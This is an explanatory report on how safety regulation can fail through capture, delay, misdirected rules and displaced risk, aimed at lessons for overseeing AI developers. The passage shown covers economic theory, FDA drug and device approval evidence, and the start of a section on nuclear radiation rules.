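# When regulation makes things worse: the evidence and what it means for overseeing AI developers

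## What regulation is for and how it can fail

Regulation is the use of rules, enforced by the state, to control what firms and individuals may do. Some rules fix prices or limit who can enter a trade. Safety rules limit what a factory may release into a river, or require a manufacturer to test a drug before selling it. In the United States, modern regulation developed around railroads, banks and food. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first independent federal regulator, in 1887, and widened federal control over finance and labour during the New Deal of the 1930s. From the 1970s it removed many of the controls on airlines, trucking and telecommunications, partly because economists had argued that they protected the companies more than their customers. Economists and legal scholars have long asked whether safety rules can also do harm, either by making the public less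 safe or by making it poorer without making it safer. Proposals to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have revived that question.

Self-regulation means safety rules that a company writes, applies and can drop by itself. Outside oversight means checks on a company by a body it does not control, such as a regulator, a court, an insurer or an independent auditor. Regulation is only one form of outside oversight. A bad regulation is not in itself an argument for self-regulation, because a court or an insurer might do the job better.

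The economic case for regulation starts from two market failures. The first is harm to third parties, which economists call an externality. Suppose a safer valve adds $50 to the cost of a chemical tank and prevents $80 of expected damage, of which $60 would fall on the neighbours and $20 on the tank's owner. Society gains $30 from the valve, but the owner would pay $50 to avoid a $20 loss, and so leaves it out. The second is hidden information. A buyer who cannot tell a sound valve from a poor one will not pay extra for the sound one, so a manufacturer who spends more on safety loses the sale. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, a paper on comparing AI policies, add coordination failures and risks to a whole system, such as a banking panic. Lawsuits, insurance premiums and concern for reputation partly correct these failures without a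 regulator, though how much they do so varies a good deal between industries.

None of this guarantees that an actual rule will improve on the market it is meant to correct. Rules go wrong in four main ways: the industry captures them, they come too late, they target the wrong thing, or they shift the harm elsewhere.

### Capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers a rule or regulator away from the public interest and towards its own. This is puzzling in a democracy, where consumers vastly outnumber producers. Mancur Olson explained it in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) by asking what a single member of a group gains by working for the group. Everyone in an industry benefits from a favourable law whether or not they paid for the campaign, so each has a reason to let the others pay. This free riding is a bigger problem in larger groups. Olson's *collective action*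 (2008), an entry in an economics dictionary, shows that a member who acts alone keeps a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten identical members and a millionth in a group of a million.

If a rule moves one dollar from each of 100 million people to ten firms, each firm stands to gain $10 million. A single firm could pay for an entire $3 million lobbying campaign for the rule and still come out $7 million ahead. A $3 million campaign against the rule would save the public $100 million, but any one person who paid for it would get back only a dollar. Most people would spend more than a dollar's worth of time just finding out that the rule exists.

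Olson's evidence was that many lobbying organisations are small. Of 421 American trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Particular industries have the advantage on questions that matter greatly to them and slightly to others. Later users of the theory tend to forget that Olson did not extend this advantage to business as a whole. Business is a large group with the same free-rider problem as everyone else, and it had failed to stop progressive taxation or the growth of social welfare laws.

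Six years later, George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) turned this logic into a general claim that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it is designed and run mainly for their benefit. He treated regulation as something that politicians supply and industries buy with votes and money. His most useful example is the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although refiners would have been just as satisfied with $2.5 billion in cash. An industry would prefer the more wasteful quota because it would have to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer the subsidy attracted. Stigler therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let any new trunk carrier start since the board's creation in 1938.

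Stigler tested the theory on state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Three variables (trucks on farms, the average length of a rail haul, and road quality) accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Limits were tighter where rail hauls were short, which is where trucks hurt the railroads most. This result is suggestive, but a legislature with no interest in helping railroads would also have considered road quality. Stronger evidence comes from Texas and Louisiana, which capped loads at 7,000 pounds for trucks serving two or more railroad stations and 14,000 pounds for trucks serving only one. Road wear can't explain that difference. Stigler's second test, of when states began to license eleven occupations, gave weaker results, which he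 conceded were not robust. An essay in ProMarket on the article's fiftieth anniversary puts overclaiming first among the article's faults.

Sam Peltzman, another economist of the Chicago school, loosened the theory in 1976 in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*. He supposed that a regulator sets a price p so as to maximise political support, M(p, π), where π is the industry's profit. Support falls as the price rises, because consumers vote, and it rises with profit, because producers give money and help. Profit depends on the price in turn: π = f(p). The regulator stops raising the price when a further small rise would lose as much support among consumers as it wins among producers, that is, when

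f′(p) = −M_p / M_π

M_p is the change in support from a small rise in price, which is negative, and M_π is the change in support from a small rise in profit, which is positive. The right-hand side is therefore positive, so profit is still rising with price at the price the regulator sets. A monopolist would keep raising the price until f′(p) fell to zero. On this account, the industry normally gets some of what it wants but almost never all of it, and consumers keep some protection even when the regulator cares only about staying in office.

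Safety rules can favour some firms over others without any such bargain over prices. If compliance costs $2 million a year whatever a firm's size, it takes 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a company selling $1 billion and 20 per cent of one selling $10 million. Such a cost is a barrier to entry because newcomers must bear it and established firms can bear it more easily. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman thinks the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer but had fixed costs that drove out many small ones. Politics can also favour small firms. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest 3.8 per cent.

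In the 1970s, Bruce Yandle worked at a White House agency that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected companies to plead for relief from costly rules, but some were afraid that the agency would succeed in removing them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), his paper, explained this using the American laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because they closed competitors for a day. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can repeat in public, and the bootleggers profit from the law. The theory is good at explaining why such rules last, but it is easy to misuse when judging them, because a rule that enriches someone may still prevent the harm it was meant to prevent.

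Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, disagree with the Chicago tradition on roughly this point. Stigler held that one should infer the real purpose of a law from its effects. Carpenter and Moss object that every rule redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find them and see capture everywhere. They argue that anyone who alleges capture must give an account of the public interest that others could show to be mistaken, and must show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry. Evidence of motive is not enough, because they must also show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Their example of weak evidence is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and later attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate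 Commerce Act, because the commission could be made useful to the railroads. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, though it contains only a prediction by one man with a stake in the outcome.

A standard this strict may miss real cases, as Carpenter and Moss accept, because companies seldom write their intentions down. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* notes their admission in a footnote that probably no case meets the test without controversy, though the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest. The public interest is the hardest element to define. Carpenter, in ProMarket, suggests taking it from the statutes that Congress has passed, which works when a regulator departs from its mandate but not when the industry shaped the statute. It seems more sensible to use the three elements as a checklist, and to report which of them have evidence in each alleged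 case, than to use them as a pass-or-fail test. Contact between regulator and industry is not one of the elements. Reiss (2014) objects to calling a close relationship in itself "capture", since regulators need information that only the industry has.

Capture can also weaken rules. Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive capture when firms get a rule softened, or left unenforced, against the public interest, and they think most of the plausible cases of recent decades are of this kind. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 specialists in American AI policy, who were also chiefly worried about this kind of capture. Repeal solves the problem when a rule blocks competitors, but not when the industry has already weakened the rule.

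### Slowness

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in the life of a technology, when it is still easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then people have built factories, careers and habits around the technology, and they will defend them.

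A related idea is the pacing problem, the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the rules for it. Legislatures stall, agencies take years to revise a rule, and courts take years to interpret it, so some products fall under rules written for their predecessors and others under none. A faster legislature would narrow that gap but still face Collingridge's dilemma, because it would know too little about the technology at the early stage and may write a wrong guess into law. Carvão and colleagues raise this danger for AI, where detailed mandates could lock in early assumptions about how the systems work.

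Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* compared the dilemma with some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found it real but far from fatal. Regulation usually lagged and then caught up. Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road before anyone began to clean them up. Advocates of control often lost at first, but their case became easier to win as the number of cars rose and engineers showed that cleaner engines were affordable. Parson explains that new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. A new engine, for example, still emits gases that chemists already know how to trace. He expects more difficulty with risks that depend on how people respond to a technology, and with technologies whose capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined. General-purpose AI fits both descriptions. He adds that catching up late counts as success only if the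 damage done in the meantime is reversible.

As Genus and Stirling summarise it, Collingridge's advice was to prefer decisions that people can correct, by keeping several technical options open and choosing many small installations over a few huge ones. The same reasoning favours rules that a regulator can amend without reopening the whole political fight.

Where a product needs permission before sale, slow review also harms everyone who would have benefited from the product in the meantime. Stigler reports an early measurement by Robert Gerwig, who found that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6 per cent more than gas sold within a state because of the administrative costs of federal review, including delay.

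### Misdirected rules

A misdirected rule makes firms spend effort on something other than the harm it was meant to prevent. Stupidity is rarely the cause. Yandle first assumed that regulators who chose expensive methods did not understand economics, but when he met them he found that many did. They were acting in their own interest, trying to avoid mistakes, keep enforcement costs down and avoid annoying legislators. A simple, uniform rule helps with the first two aims because inspectors can check it and nobody has to make a judgement for which they might later be blamed.

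His example is a rule that required petrochemical plants to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack. A limit for the whole plant would have let managers make the cuts where they were cheapest, with the same effect on the air. The uniform rule was easier to enforce but cost the firms more. Pollution still fell, so the rule wasted only money.

Regulation works worse when what inspectors can measure is a poor guide to the harm. Parson gives the example of environmental impact assessment, which reformers introduced so that governments would consider damage before approving a project. Damage proved harder to predict than a document was to produce, and in many places the assessment became a formality. Because regulators reward what they can measure, firms supply that, and a firm can comply fully without learning anything about the risk.

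Measurable proxies can work even when they are crude, as speed limits do because speed tracks the danger of driving. Crude rules also leave the regulator less discretion, which can be misused. In 1975 Senate testimony reprinted by Carpenter and Moss, Donald Baker of the Justice Department blamed the Civil Aeronautics Board's failures on its broad discretion, which it had used in favour of the airlines. Discretion lets a regulator pursue the actual harm, but it also gives the industry something to lobby for. Since a rigid rule is harder for the industry to influence but more likely to miss the harm, anyone designing a safety rule has to accept some of one risk to reduce the other.

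### Displacement

Displacement occurs when a rule suppresses a harm in one place and the harm moves to another product, firm or country. The standard treatment, John Graham and Jonathan Wiener's *Risk versus Risk* (1995), distinguishes the target risk, which a measure is meant to reduce, from the countervailing risks it creates. It sorts countervailing risks by whether they involve the same kind of harm as the target risk and whether they fall on the same people.

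A town might order a factory to stop using a solvent that causes cancer among its neighbours. If the factory switches to another solvent that also causes cancer, the same people face the same harm, which Graham and Wiener call a risk offset. If the new solvent is safe to breathe but flammable, the neighbours face a different danger (risk substitution). If the owner moves the old process to a different town, other people get the cancer (risk transfer). If the factory starts washing its parts in a way that poisons fish downstream, both the harm and the victims change (risk transformation). The last two are the most politically tempting because the people who suffer may have no vote in the town.

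Yandle describes a real case in which people's behaviour offset the benefits of a regulation. American regulators required catalytic converters on cars, but the converters worked only with unleaded petrol, which cost more than leaded. Some drivers bought leaded petrol anyway and ruined their converters, so their cars polluted more than cars with slightly modified engines would have. Firms can respond in similar ways. Carvão and colleagues mention companies that move to places with looser rules, or redesign a product so that the risk remains but is harder to see. American banks have been able to change their legal form to come under the least demanding regulator.

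Judging a rule that moves some harm elsewhere requires comparing how much harm moved with how much disappeared, and counting unplanned benefits as well as unplanned harms. A rule that prevents 100 injuries in one place and causes 30 in another still reduces injuries by 70. Graham and Wiener wanted regulators to weigh the risk a rule reduces against the risk it creates, and to look for "risk-superior" measures that reduce both. They did not conclude that regulators should do nothing.

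### Worse than what?

Carvão and colleagues define regulatory failure as an intervention that misses its stated objectives or produces net social harm. A rule that was supposed to halve road deaths but cut them by only a fifth has missed its objective, yet few people would want it repealed. In this report, regulation makes things worse only if it produces net harm compared with what would have happened without it.

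Suppose a safety rule costs $400 million a year and, as first drafted, would prevent $1 billion of harm, for a net gain of $600 million. The industry then obtains exemptions, and the rule as passed prevents only $700 million of harm at the same cost. The public has lost $300 million a year to lobbying but is still $300 million better off than with no rule. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. If the exemptions had been so wide that the rule prevented only $300 million of harm, the public would be $100 million worse off than with no rule, which is strong capture. In the volume's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is far less common than weak. Any actual rule will look worse than an ideal one, so showing that a rule did harm requires comparing it with what would really have replaced it. Even a very expensive rule may be much better than that alternative.

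Yandle's example of catalytic converters shows how easy it is to confuse the two comparisons. He complained that a different plan would have cleaned the air more cheaply. That may well be right, and it is a reason to write a better rule, but it doesn't show that American air was dirtier than it would have been with no rule on exhausts.

A rule's effects should be judged against what would have happened without it. There would usually still have been lawsuits, insurers, customers, older laws, voluntary measures by companies, and trends already under way, and a before-and-after comparison misses all of these. Small banks closed after Dodd-Frank, but the number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s, so only the closures beyond that trend can count against the law. The same applies to apparent benefits. Parson cites estimates that pollution from American coal-fired power stations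 caused 23,600 deaths in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, and credits tighter controls. Crediting the controls with the full reduction of 10,400 assumes that the power stations would otherwise have stayed as dirty as they were.

The evidence for judging AI rules by this standard comes from eight cases. Four predate modern AI: the approval of drugs and medical devices, nuclear power, export controls on encryption, and the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. The other four concern data and AI: European data protection and AI law, New York City's law on hiring software, company influence on American laws for the most capable AI models, and a June 2026 order against two models made by Anthropic. Each case illustrates a different failure or mixture of failures, and each has either measured results or a documented record. Because the cases were chosen on the grounds that something may have gone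 wrong, they can't show how often regulation fails. Parson, who looked at the wider record of industrial democracies in controlling pollution and other technological risks, called it a "remarkable success".

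## Drug and device approval in the United States: the cost of delay

No company may sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. This keeps dangerous and useless drugs away from patients, but it also makes patients wait for good ones. Since the early 1970s, economists and doctors have tried to work out which effect is larger.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

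Under a 1938 law, a manufacturer had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it after sixty days unless the agency objected. The manufacturer did not have to prove that the drug worked, and could give an unapproved drug to doctors for "investigation" with almost no supervision. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on drug prices and misleading advertising, but his bill lacked support until the thalidomide disaster.

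Thalidomide was a German sedative that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, a review of the drug's history. It caused severe birth defects, especially missing or shortened limbs, in more than 10,000 babies. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve it because the evidence of its safety was mostly anecdotal. By then the American distributor had sent 2.5 million "experimental" tablets to 1,200 doctors, according to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977). About 20,000 Americans took them, including 624 women whose doctors reported them as pregnant. Seidman counts ten babies harmed by these tablets, and the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* puts the national total from all sources at 17.

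Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments unanimously in October 1962, after dropping most of Kefauver's measures on price competition. Manufacturers now had to prove that a drug worked, using "adequate and well-controlled" clinical studies. Before testing a drug on people, they had to submit a plan to the FDA and get the subjects' consent. A drug was no longer approved automatically if the FDA failed to act within sixty days. The FDA also gained control over prescription drug advertising, and had to re-examine the drugs it had cleared since 1938 on safety alone.

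Kelsey had stopped thalidomide under the old law. The controls on experimental use addressed what had gone wrong in America, but the requirement to prove effectiveness addressed a different problem, since thalidomide was an effective sedative. The new requirements were also expensive. The drug company Parke-Davis sent the FDA 430 pages about one new drug in 1958, 12,370 pages about a contraceptive in 1962, and about 72,000 pages about an anaesthetic in 1968.

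### Two errors and unequal blame

A regulator can make two kinds of mistake when deciding whether to approve a product. It can approve a harmful or useless product (a Type I error), or it can reject or delay a good one (a Type II error). For a given amount of evidence, a stricter standard leads to fewer Type I errors but more Type II errors. More evidence can reduce both, but patients go without the product while researchers collect that evidence.

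Officials get most of their blame for approving harmful drugs (Type I errors). When a drug maims people, newspapers can photograph the victims and Congress can question the official who approved it. When a patient dies two years before a useful drug arrives, the family has usually never heard of the drug. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said the agency could not find any congressional hearing into its failure to approve a new drug. He said hearings that criticised approvals were so frequent that the agency had not tried to count them.

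Seidman reports that the FDA approved no new drugs for heart disease or circulation between 1968 and 1972. Staff told him that one official, who distrusted everything the companies said, had been able to block them. When managers moved sceptical reviewers to other jobs, associates of the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader accused them of giving in to the industry. A government inquiry reported in 1977 that the managers had used improper and sometimes unlawful methods, but had acted on their own view that approval should be easier. The inquiry did not find that the industry had brought the change about, so the episode falls short of regulatory capture.

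### Peltzman's estimate

American companies introduced 233 new chemical entities, meaning drugs made from compounds never sold before, from 1957 to 1961, 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that, according to Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). In 1973, Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the amendments' cost. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the supply of new drugs responded to measures of demand, such as the number of prescriptions. He then projected that relationship past 1962 and treated the gap between the predicted and actual numbers of new drugs as the effect of the amendments. By this method, the amendments accounted for the entire fall.

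Peltzman tested whether the drugs lost after the 1962 amendments were likely to have been useless. He reasoned that if false claims had led doctors to prescribe useless drugs before 1962, they would have prescribed them less as they learned the truth. He compared demand for drugs soon after launch with demand four years later, found little difference, and concluded that there had been little waste. He estimated that the amendments saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs. Against that, he estimated that consumers lost $300 million to $400 million a year from having fewer drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million from weaker competition, for a net loss of $250 million to $350 million a year.

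The weakest step is attributing the whole gap to the law. The decline in new drugs began before the amendments took effect, and other countries had one too. Peltzman's model partly allowed for the earlier fall by tying new drugs to growth in demand, but it left out changes on the supply side. Grabowski and colleagues list several. Researchers may have used up the easiest discoveries in the 1950s, and better toxicology would have led companies to test more even without the law. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers, and the economist Stanley Lebergott told the Senate that fewer adventurous drugs would have entered testing even if the FDA had done nothing.

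Peltzman's test for waste assumes that doctors find out within four years whether a drug works. But Seidman points out that doctors learn little from experience without large controlled experiments, and rely heavily on what the manufacturer tells them. Steady sales could therefore mean either that a drug worked or that nobody had discovered that it didn't. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, adds that worthless patent medicines were often extremely profitable. Expert ratings gave Peltzman some support, classing fewer than a tenth of new drugs as ineffective both before and after 1962.

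The FDA replied that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same. But Grabowski and colleagues found that most academic lists of important drugs, and at least one of the FDA's own, showed a decline. A later study by Steven Wiggins, which Gieringer cites, used data from the 1970s and estimated that regulation had cut introductions of new drugs by 60 per cent. We can be fairly confident that the amendments reduced the number of new drugs, but much less confident in Peltzman's dollar figures.

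### The drug lag

The pharmacologist William Wardell studied real drugs that British patients could get and Americans could not, rather than hypothetical ones. He found that the United States lagged well behind Britain in making drugs available between 1962 and 1971, and that most of the missing drugs he examined should have been available. In 1973 the FDA told a Senate subcommittee that Americans were not missing any significant drug known to be safe and effective. The next year the head of its drugs bureau withdrew that position and called some lag "an inevitable result" of the legal standards.

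One example was practolol, a heart drug that British doctors could give to some patients who could not tolerate propranolol, the alternative sold in America. The delay deprived some Americans of a useful drug, but it also protected others from serious side effects that were discovered later. About 1,000 British patients made injury claims, 100 of them for severe injuries.

Gieringer, a critic of the FDA, used death statistics and the opinions of medical experts to estimate that new drugs cut annual deaths by 50 to 102 per 100,000 people between 1950 and 1977. That is roughly 3,700 to 7,600 fewer deaths each year than the year before. If every drug had arrived a year late, each year's death toll would have been higher by that amount, or 37,000 to 76,000 deaths a decade. However, most of these gains came from drugs approved before 1962, when delays were short. He therefore estimated how many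 deaths a one-year delay would cause, and we can't tell from his figures how many people the amendments killed.

Gieringer also considered timolol, which the FDA approved in 1981 for preventing second heart attacks. The drug could save 6,500 to 10,000 Americans a year. Counting the delay from 1974, when the first clinical evidence for such drugs appeared, he estimated that it caused 45,000 to 70,000 deaths. This is probably too high, because the early evidence was weaker than the trial that led to approval, and doctors could already prescribe propranolol, a similar drug, for the same purpose. But many were reluctant to do so without official approval, so the delay may still have caused some of the deaths.

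Some delay came from slow paperwork and could be removed without accepting weaker evidence. After congressional hearings in 1979, the FDA created a faster route for important drugs, and their average review times fell by as much as 40 per cent, to 19 months. The FDA used this route to approve Oraflex, an arthritis treatment that the manufacturer withdrew in 1982 after 11 deaths in the United States and about 60 in Britain. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers, who worked to deadlines, and reviews became much faster. Researchers disagree about whether the deadlines also led the FDA to approve more drugs that were dangerous, partly because safety withdrawals are so rare that a modest change is hard to detect.

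### How strict should a trial be?

Even if paperwork took no time, a regulator would have to decide how much proof to demand. A typical trial compares patients taking the new drug with patients taking a placebo or an existing treatment. A useless drug will sometimes look better through luck, and the usual standard gives it a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, however deadly the disease. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015, working paper; final version Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculated the chance that would minimise the total harm to patients.

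In the model, a drug either works by a fixed, modest amount or does nothing and has side effects, and before the trial both are equally likely. Suppose N people have the disease and each group in the trial has n patients. Let α be the chance that a useless drug passes and β the chance that an effective one fails. Let c₁ be the harm per patient from a useless drug and c₂ the harm per patient from lacking an effective one. The expected harm is

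½ (Nc₁α + Nc₂β + nc₁ + γnNc₂)

The first two terms are the harms from Type I and Type II errors. The third is the harm to trial patients who take a useless drug. The fourth is the harm to everyone who waits while the trial recruits. How much each additional patient adds to this fourth term depends on γ, which the paper sets at 0.00004.

Both harms are on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death. From American health statistics, Montazerhodjat and Lo set c₁ at 0.07 for every drug, and c₂ at 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. The trial gives the drug a score, which averages 0 for a useless drug and d for an effective one, where d grows with the size of the trial. The pass mark that minimises expected harm is

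λ = d/2 − ln(c₂/c₁)/d

If the two errors are equally harmful, the logarithm is zero and the pass mark lies halfway between the two averages. For pancreatic cancer, rejecting a good drug is about ten times as harmful as approving a bad one. The best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, which makes d about 2.83 and the pass mark 1.42 − 0.82 = 0.60. Before rounding, a useless drug has a 27.9 per cent chance of passing. For prostate cancer, the side effects of a bad drug outweigh the harm of the disease under existing treatment. The best trial has 2,414 patients in each group, the pass mark rises to 2.25, and a useless drug has a 1.2 per cent chance of passing. In the final version, these chances range from 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and from 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

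The usual 2.5 per cent threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 deadly diseases in the working paper and too lenient for the other five, which include diabetes and breast cancer. The best thresholds depend heavily on the model's assumptions. If a pancreatic cancer drug has a 60 per cent chance of working instead of 50, the best threshold rises to 51.2 per cent. The model also sets the harm of rejecting an effective drug equal to the whole burden of the disease, although few drugs remove all of it. If a drug removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, rejecting an effective drug would be about as harmful as approving an ineffective one, and the threshold for a trial of the same size would be about 8 per cent. The model also leaves out the possibility that companies might bring weaker drugs to trial if the standard were lower. These objections don't undermine the argument for varying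 the threshold with the severity of the disease, but they greatly weaken the case for approving more than a quarter of ineffective cancer drugs.

### Medical devices: what happened when the rules were relaxed

The best evidence on what happens under lighter regulation comes from medical devices, because the FDA has relaxed its rules for some types and not others. Since 1976 it has sorted devices into three classes. Makers of Class I devices, the least risky, generally need only register their factories. For Class II, they usually have to show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which costs an average of $24 million and takes ten months. Class III generally requires clinical evidence and costs an average of $75 million.

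Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied device types that the FDA moved down a class. He compared the change in each with the change in similar types that stayed in their class. If injuries fell by 50 among reclassified devices and by 20 among the others, for example, he would attribute a fall of 30 to the reclassification. This difference-in-differences method works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Rogers found no sign that their trends had differed in the preceding decade, and he got similar results with three different comparison groups.

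The FDA, on its own initiative, moved twelve device types, including soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II. Patents and submissions of new devices rose by 140 to 337 per cent, depending on the measure and the comparison group. The number of new firms rose sevenfold, although from only one per device type every ten years. Firms with the least experience of the FDA increased their submissions by about 850 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the most experienced, which suggests the old rules had been a barrier to entry. Serious injuries showed no consistent change, but Rogers's preferred comparison suggests a sizeable rise in hospitalisations. With only twelve device types, the study can't rule out real harm.

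Moving devices such as ventilator tubing from Class II to Class I had a smaller effect on innovation. The number of new firms rose by 72 per cent, and the price of outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32 per cent. Surprisingly, reported hospitalisations were 61 to 71 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been. Deaths seem to have fallen too, but they had averaged only 0.2 a year per device type.

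Rogers's main explanation is legal liability. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave makers of many Class II devices substantial protection against lawsuits. Class I devices had no such protection, so manufacturers faced a greater risk of lawsuits when the FDA stopped reviewing their devices. Safety improved more among large firms, which had assets to lose, than among small ones, which could escape large damages by going bankrupt. When the FDA relaxed the rules in 2015 for devices that had already lost their legal protection, safety did not improve. Marginal Revolution's *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022) puts more weight on innovation, because the equivalence test had discouraged firms from replacing old technology with safer designs. Innovation may have helped, but the 2015 result suggests that it was not enough without the threat of lawsuits.

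The courts replaced another form of outside oversight, so the safety gains do not show that device makers can be left to regulate themselves. Rogers suggests requiring small firms to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer with money at stake would monitor them.

The results also apply only to established devices that the FDA already considered relatively safe. Reclassification worked better for older types, whose faults engineers understood. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II made injuries more severe if the type was less than about 30 years old, and less severe if it was older; for moves from Class II to Class I, the threshold was about 63 years. More than 80 per cent of Class III device types are already more than 30 years old, so the FDA could relax the rules for many of them, but the estimates weigh against doing so early in the life of a technology.

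### The case for a strict regulator

Gieringer estimates that thalidomide would have injured another 10,000 to 19,000 Americans if the FDA had approved it. He thinks the country was lucky. The drug's effects did not appear in 13 of 22 later animal experiments, so more laboratory tests might have missed them. News of injured babies in Europe settled the matter, but it arrived in time only because the manufacturer needed permission and Kelsey had not given it. The benefit depended on other countries using the drug first. If they had all been as cautious as the FDA, the first victims might have been American.

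Approval prevents other harm besides disasters. People who take a useless drug instead of an effective one are as hard to identify as people who die waiting for a drug to be approved. Gieringer's list of drug accidents omits them, and it also omits drugs that companies abandoned because they expected them to fail the FDA's tests.

Mandatory trials also produce information that a market may not. A company has little reason to pay for an experiment that could show its product to be useless. Before 1962, much of the evidence that reached the FDA consisted of testimonials. In an FDA history, agency official Robert Temple calls the demand for well-controlled studies "a revolutionary requirement". Seidman reports that manufacturers made broader claims and gave fewer warnings for the same kinds of drugs in Latin America, where rules were looser, than in the United States. Concern for reputation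 was evidently not enough to make them candid. Someone has to test a drug before anyone can write an accurate warning for it, which is a difficulty for Gieringer's own proposal to let patients buy unapproved drugs with a warning on the label.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that a regulator that companies fear can also help them, because its approval makes people willing to use new medicines. Suppose half of all new drugs are worth $100 to a patient and half are worth nothing, and nobody can tell which is which. A patient would pay at most $50 for a new drug, so a good drug that costs $60 to make would never reach the market. If a regulator removes four-fifths of the useless drugs, the average value of the rest rises to about $83, and the good drug becomes worth selling. Approval has this effect only if people believe the regulator would have refused a bad drug, so some of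 the FDA's caution protects the value of its approvals.

Two findings count against Carpenter's argument. Peltzman found that demand for new drugs was lower after 1962, although the thalidomide scare could have hidden a gain in confidence. Rogers found that more firms entered the market when the rules were relaxed, but doctors had used the devices in his study for decades and did not need the FDA to tell them what they were buying. Carpenter's argument is strongest for new drugs, where buyers know least.

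The evidence on both sides is mostly about how strict approval should be. Britain regulated drugs too, and Peltzman's baseline was the 1938 law, which already required evidence of safety. Even if his estimates are right, they support returning to that law and provide little evidence about a market with no approval at all. Wardell, one of the main researchers to document the drug lag, wanted to keep the regulator. He proposed releasing new drugs earlier to doctors and hospitals equipped to monitor them, and watching for side effects after approval, so that some patients could benefit while researchers were still collecting evidence.

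## Nuclear power: safety rules that favoured coal

Patients go without a drug while the FDA delays it, but when a regulator makes nuclear power more expensive, people still get electricity, with more of it coming from burning coal and gas. Smoke from coal-fired power stations kills thousands of people a year, and reactors emit none. A rule that makes reactors safer can therefore cause more deaths than it prevents if it leads power companies to burn more coal.

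Critics of American nuclear regulation think it has done more harm than good since the 1970s. They are right only if regulation caused much of the rise in the cost of nuclear power, and the coal and gas burned instead did more harm than the rules prevented.

### A rule without a clear stopping point

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has licensed civilian reactors in the United States since 1975, bases its radiation rules on the linear no-threshold model. This model assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose and that no dose is harmless. A common estimate is that 100,000 millirems raise a person's risk of dying of cancer by about 5 percentage points. A licensed facility may expose a member of the public to at most 100 millirems a year. If the model is right, that dose raises the risk by a thousandth as much, or about 1 in 20,000.

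The model extends a relationship that scientists have observed at high doses to low doses, where the data can neither confirm nor refute it. If a million people each received 100 millirems, the model predicts 50 extra cancer deaths on top of the roughly 200,000 that would happen anyway. Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that it is much harder at doses below a few hundred millirems to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer.

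If every dose of radiation does some harm, staying below a legal limit does not prevent all harm. American rules therefore also require operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), but it is difficult to decide what is reasonable.

Suppose electricity from coal costs $60 per megawatt-hour, and a nuclear plant with basic protection could produce it for $40. A regulator who considers any protection reasonable as long as the plant can still compete could demand another $20 of protection, raising the cost to $60. If an engineer then cuts the basic cost to $30, the regulator demands $30 of extra protection, and the total returns to $60. Under this rule, spending on extra protection always equals the price of coal power minus the basic cost, so no invention can make nuclear power cheaper than coal.

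A regulator who compared costs with benefits would stop adding requirements sooner. Suppose the first $5 of extra protection prevents $20 of harm, the next $5 prevents $6, and the next $5 prevents $1. This regulator would require $10 of protection, however much the basic plant cost. The total cost would be $50 before the engineer's invention and $40 after it, so the invention would still save the full $10.

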